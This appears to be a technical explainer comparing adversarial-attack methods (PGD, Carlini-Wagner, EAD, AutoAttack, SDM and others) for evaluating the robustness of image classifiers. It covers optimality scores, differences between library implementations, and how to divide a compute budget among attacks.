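An attack's "optimality" measures how close its curve of robust accuracy comes to the best curve, which combines the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks found:

optimality = (area under a curve with no successful attacks - area under this attack's curve) / (area under a curve with no successful attacks - area under the best curve)

All the areas stop at the epsilon where the best curve reaches zero.

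The five images from the first section have smallest perturbations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. The area under the best curve is their average, 0.034. If every attack had failed, accuracy would have stayed at 80% up to 0.09, giving an area of 0.072. The area under the best curve is 0.038 smaller.

Suppose one attack needs 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 for the three middle images and fails on the last. Its area is 0.038, so it removes 0.034 and scores 89%. Another attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image except the second, where it fails. Its area is 0.050, so it scores only 58%. Missing an easy image lowers the score a lot, but missing the hardest one has no effect because that image counts as 0.09 in any case.

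The hardest image also affects the score for the other images. If its smallest perturbation were 0.5 instead of 0.09, the first attack would score 99% with the same perturbations for the other images. One unusually robust image may therefore partly explain a high score, so small differences between high scores deserve little weight.

### Where PGD, Carlini-Wagner and EAD stand

The global score is an attack's average over the networks for one dataset. On CIFAR-10, the best available versions of the older attacks compare with the winners as follows:

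| Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack | 93.2% (PDPGD) | 92.9% (DDN and Auto-PGD) | 97.6% (targeted Auto-PGD) |
| PGD | 56% | 83% | 91–95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | | 82% | 62.5% |
| EAD | About 70% | | |
| FGSM or its one-step equivalent | 28% | 38% | 63% |

(The L2 figures for PGD and Carlini-Wagner are averages of the published scores for the five networks.)

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) adjusts the relative weight of distance and loss during a single run, so unlike EAD, it doesn't have to repeat the search for each value of c. Targeted Auto-PGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. Among attacks that change as few values as possible (L0), σ-zero clearly scored highest, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet.

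PGD is still a good attack under L-infinity, where it came fourth, but a poor one under L1. The L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner did no better than FGSM, although it used about 2,000 passes and FGSM used 60, including its search for epsilon.

Carlini-Wagner's L2 scores varied widely between networks. One library's version scored 96.0% on the undefended network, close to the best attack's 98.9%. On the network with provable robustness, it scored 58.2%, compared with 88.7% for DDN. Carlini-Wagner is therefore adequate for an ordinary network, even with this small budget, but less reliable on unusual ones.

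EAD did better on ImageNet, where it scored 90.7% and the winner, an L1 version of Auto-PGD, scored 98%. EAD used only about 600 of its 2,000 passes there, and between 440 and 730 on the CIFAR-10 networks. Its low scores may be partly due to default settings that stop it too early, so this is not quite a comparison at equal compute.

These scores are relative to the attacks in the pool, which all use gradients. Auto-PGD scored 95.8% under L2 on the network by Xiao and others. But in Croce and Hein's earlier L-infinity tests of the same defence, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found far more errors than Auto-PGD. On a network like this, 95.8% may mean only that Auto-PGD came close to the best of several attacks that all relied on misleading gradients.

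### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26%. ART's version used up its passes before it could try smaller epsilons because it restarts five times by default, while the original restarts only once. Under L2 on the same adversarially trained network, the basic iterative method, PGD's predecessor, scored 95.0% in one library and 0.7% in ART.

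The code written by an attack's designers is not always the best implementation. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L-infinity, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss and the original uses cross-entropy. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the original was among the best attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same cross-entropy loss.

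Some published optimality scores also conflict with the definition of optimality. Under L2, the Auto-PGD in the library torchattacks made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never attacked. Its success rate of 5.2% on the undefended network can only be the share of images that the network already got wrong. Its score should be zero by the formula, but is listed as 66.2%. Other attacks with low success rates have similarly high scores, so only the scores of attacks that nearly always succeeded are safe to use. The leading attacks nearly always succeeded, and so did the versions of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and EAD compared above, except for the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner, and Carlini-Wagner on the networks with provable robustness or abrupt jumps.

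*Evaluating the Evaluators* summarises the benchmark without adding experiments. It names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the consistently strong attacks, and warns that a certificate of robustness based on a faulty attack may be worthless. A simple precaution is to first run the chosen implementation without a distortion limit. If it doesn't fool the model on every image, something is wrong with the attack or its settings.

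### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose an attack or tune it. It runs four attacks in sequence at a fixed epsilon:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD on the DLR loss.
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm attack that steps towards an estimate of the nearest decision boundary.
4. Square Attack.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Taking the worst result for each image makes sense because the attacks fail for different reasons. The DLR loss helps when cross-entropy saturates, and Square Attack helps when the gradient is misleading.

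The number of passes AutoAttack needs depends on the model, because once one of its attacks succeeds on an image, it skips the rest. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it averaged about 195 passes per image on a network with no robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%, which works out at nearly 9,800 for each image on which every attack fails. Robust models therefore take the most passes to test, and an evaluator can't choose a quicker approximation or a more thorough search.

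Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. Under L2 that gap can be large. At the usual limit of 3.0, one ImageNet network kept 20.3% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 15.5% against a combination of other attacks. AutoAttack also does not adapt to a particular defence, such as one with a trapdoor detector.

### Dividing one budget among several attacks

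Scionis and colleagues built the combination that did better from their pool of minimum-norm attacks. They first ran the whole pool on 17 networks and recorded how the perturbations shrank as the number of passes grew. An algorithm then built the combination step by step, each time choosing the addition that raised average optimality most per pass. If 1,000 passes of one attack would add five points and 200 passes of another would add two, the algorithm chooses the second attack first.

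With 12,000 passes per image, it divided them like this:

| Norm | Division of the 12,000 passes |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; fast minimum-norm attack 300 |
| L1 | Minimum-norm Auto-PGD 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; fast minimum-norm attack 300 |
| L2 | Primal-dual gradient descent 6,100; ALMA 3,000; minimum-norm Auto-PGD 2,900 |
| L-infinity | Minimum-norm Auto-PGD 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; fast minimum-norm attack 1,000 |

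Most of the passes go to restarts and targeted runs of a few strong attacks. The fast minimum-norm attack gets very few passes under L0 and L1, apparently because it quickly finds some perturbations that the others miss and then finds few more. Dividing the passes equally among the attacks would have wasted most of those given to the fast minimum-norm attack.

Scionis and colleagues tested the result on 13 further networks at AutoAttack's usual limits. Under L2, even the 4,000-pass version was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13, and it used less computation on seven. Under L1, the 12,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack on ten. Under L-infinity it did so on only five, and the networks' robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack, which used at most a little over half the computation. AutoAttack is therefore still the better choice for the most common test,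 a single L-infinity limit.

The combinations did almost as well on the 13 new networks as on the original 17, with a gap of less than 0.4 points of optimality. That is encouraging, but nine of the 13 come from the same paper or source as one of the 17, so a new kind of defence may need a different division. The pool also contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. For those defences, AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

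A small budget can be enough to reject a new defence. Further passes can only lower the new defence's curve, so if it is already below an established defence's curve after 4,000 passes against the established defence's 12,000, it will still be below after 12,000. This ranking holds only for these attacks, because a stronger attack might still lower the established defence's curve.

### SDM

Liu and colleagues present Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), a single fixed-budget attack from May 2026, as the successor to Auto-PGD. It addresses the problem that a higher cross-entropy loss does not always mean a misclassification. On each of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, they found 190 to 202 images on which Carlini-Wagner fooled the network and PGD did not, although PGD had reached a higher loss on average. SDM failed on at most 20 of these images per network.

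SDM works in stages, each starting where the last one ended. The first lowers the true class's probability. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the second raises the leading wrong class's probability relative to the true class's. The third, fourth and fifth stages also push down the third-, fourth- and fifth-largest probabilities, which leaves more for the leading wrong class. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.40 and three wrong classes have 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, moving the 0.20 to the leading wrong class raises that class to 0.50 and fools the model without changing the cross-entropy loss.

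On CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, Liu and colleagues report these success rates against ResNet-34 networks with four kinds of adversarial training:

| Training | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Auto-PGD | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% | 53.24% |
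| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% | 51.39% |

SDM beats Auto-PGD by 4.2 points on average, but its advance over earlier attacks is probably smaller. Auto-PGD stays within a point of PGD in every row, which suggests that it was using the cross-entropy loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, switching to a better loss alone added more than four points, and the main comparison has no separate entry for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. SDM leads the best of the three earlier attacks in each row by 0.7 to 2.3 points. It does slightly worse than Auto-PGD at some larger epsilons, such as 16/255 on CIFAR-10 (92.63% against 92.93%).

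SDM's speed is more impressive. With only ten steps, it fooled the first network on 56.87% of images, slightly more than PGD did with 500. Dividing the ten steps differently gave 55.10%, and Liu and colleagues chose between the two divisions on networks that they also used in the main tests. On a large ImageNet network, SDM reached a success rate of 70.31% in about three hours, while AutoAttack took 112 hours to reach 70.52%.

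All of these results come from SDM's designers. *AttackBench* is older than SDM, and Scionis and colleagues don't include SDM in their pool, so neither comparison provides an independent check.

### Choosing an attack

The choices below are starting points for an evaluation, and an unusual defence still calls for an adaptive attack.

| Situation | Choice among the six | Stronger choice, if any |
|---|---|---|
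| Quick check | PGD with 10 to 20 steps; FGSM can expose a weak model but not vouch for a strong one | SDM, on its designers' evidence |
| Fixed L-infinity limit | PGD on the margin, with restarts | AutoAttack |
| Fixed L2 limit | PGD with L2 steps | The L2 combination of Scionis and colleagues |
| Fixed L1 limit | PGD with L1 steps | l1-APGD |
| Smallest L2 change | Carlini-Wagner | DDN, or the L2 combination if there is more compute |
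| Smallest L1 change | EAD | PDPGD, or l1-APGD repeated at different limits |
| Non-differentiable layer | BPDA with PGD | Square Attack as a further check; exact gradients if the layer is merely long or expensive |
| Randomised defence | PGD with gradients averaged over many draws, plus BPDA if a layer blocks the gradient | No general successor |
| Access to output scores only | SPSA | Square Attack |
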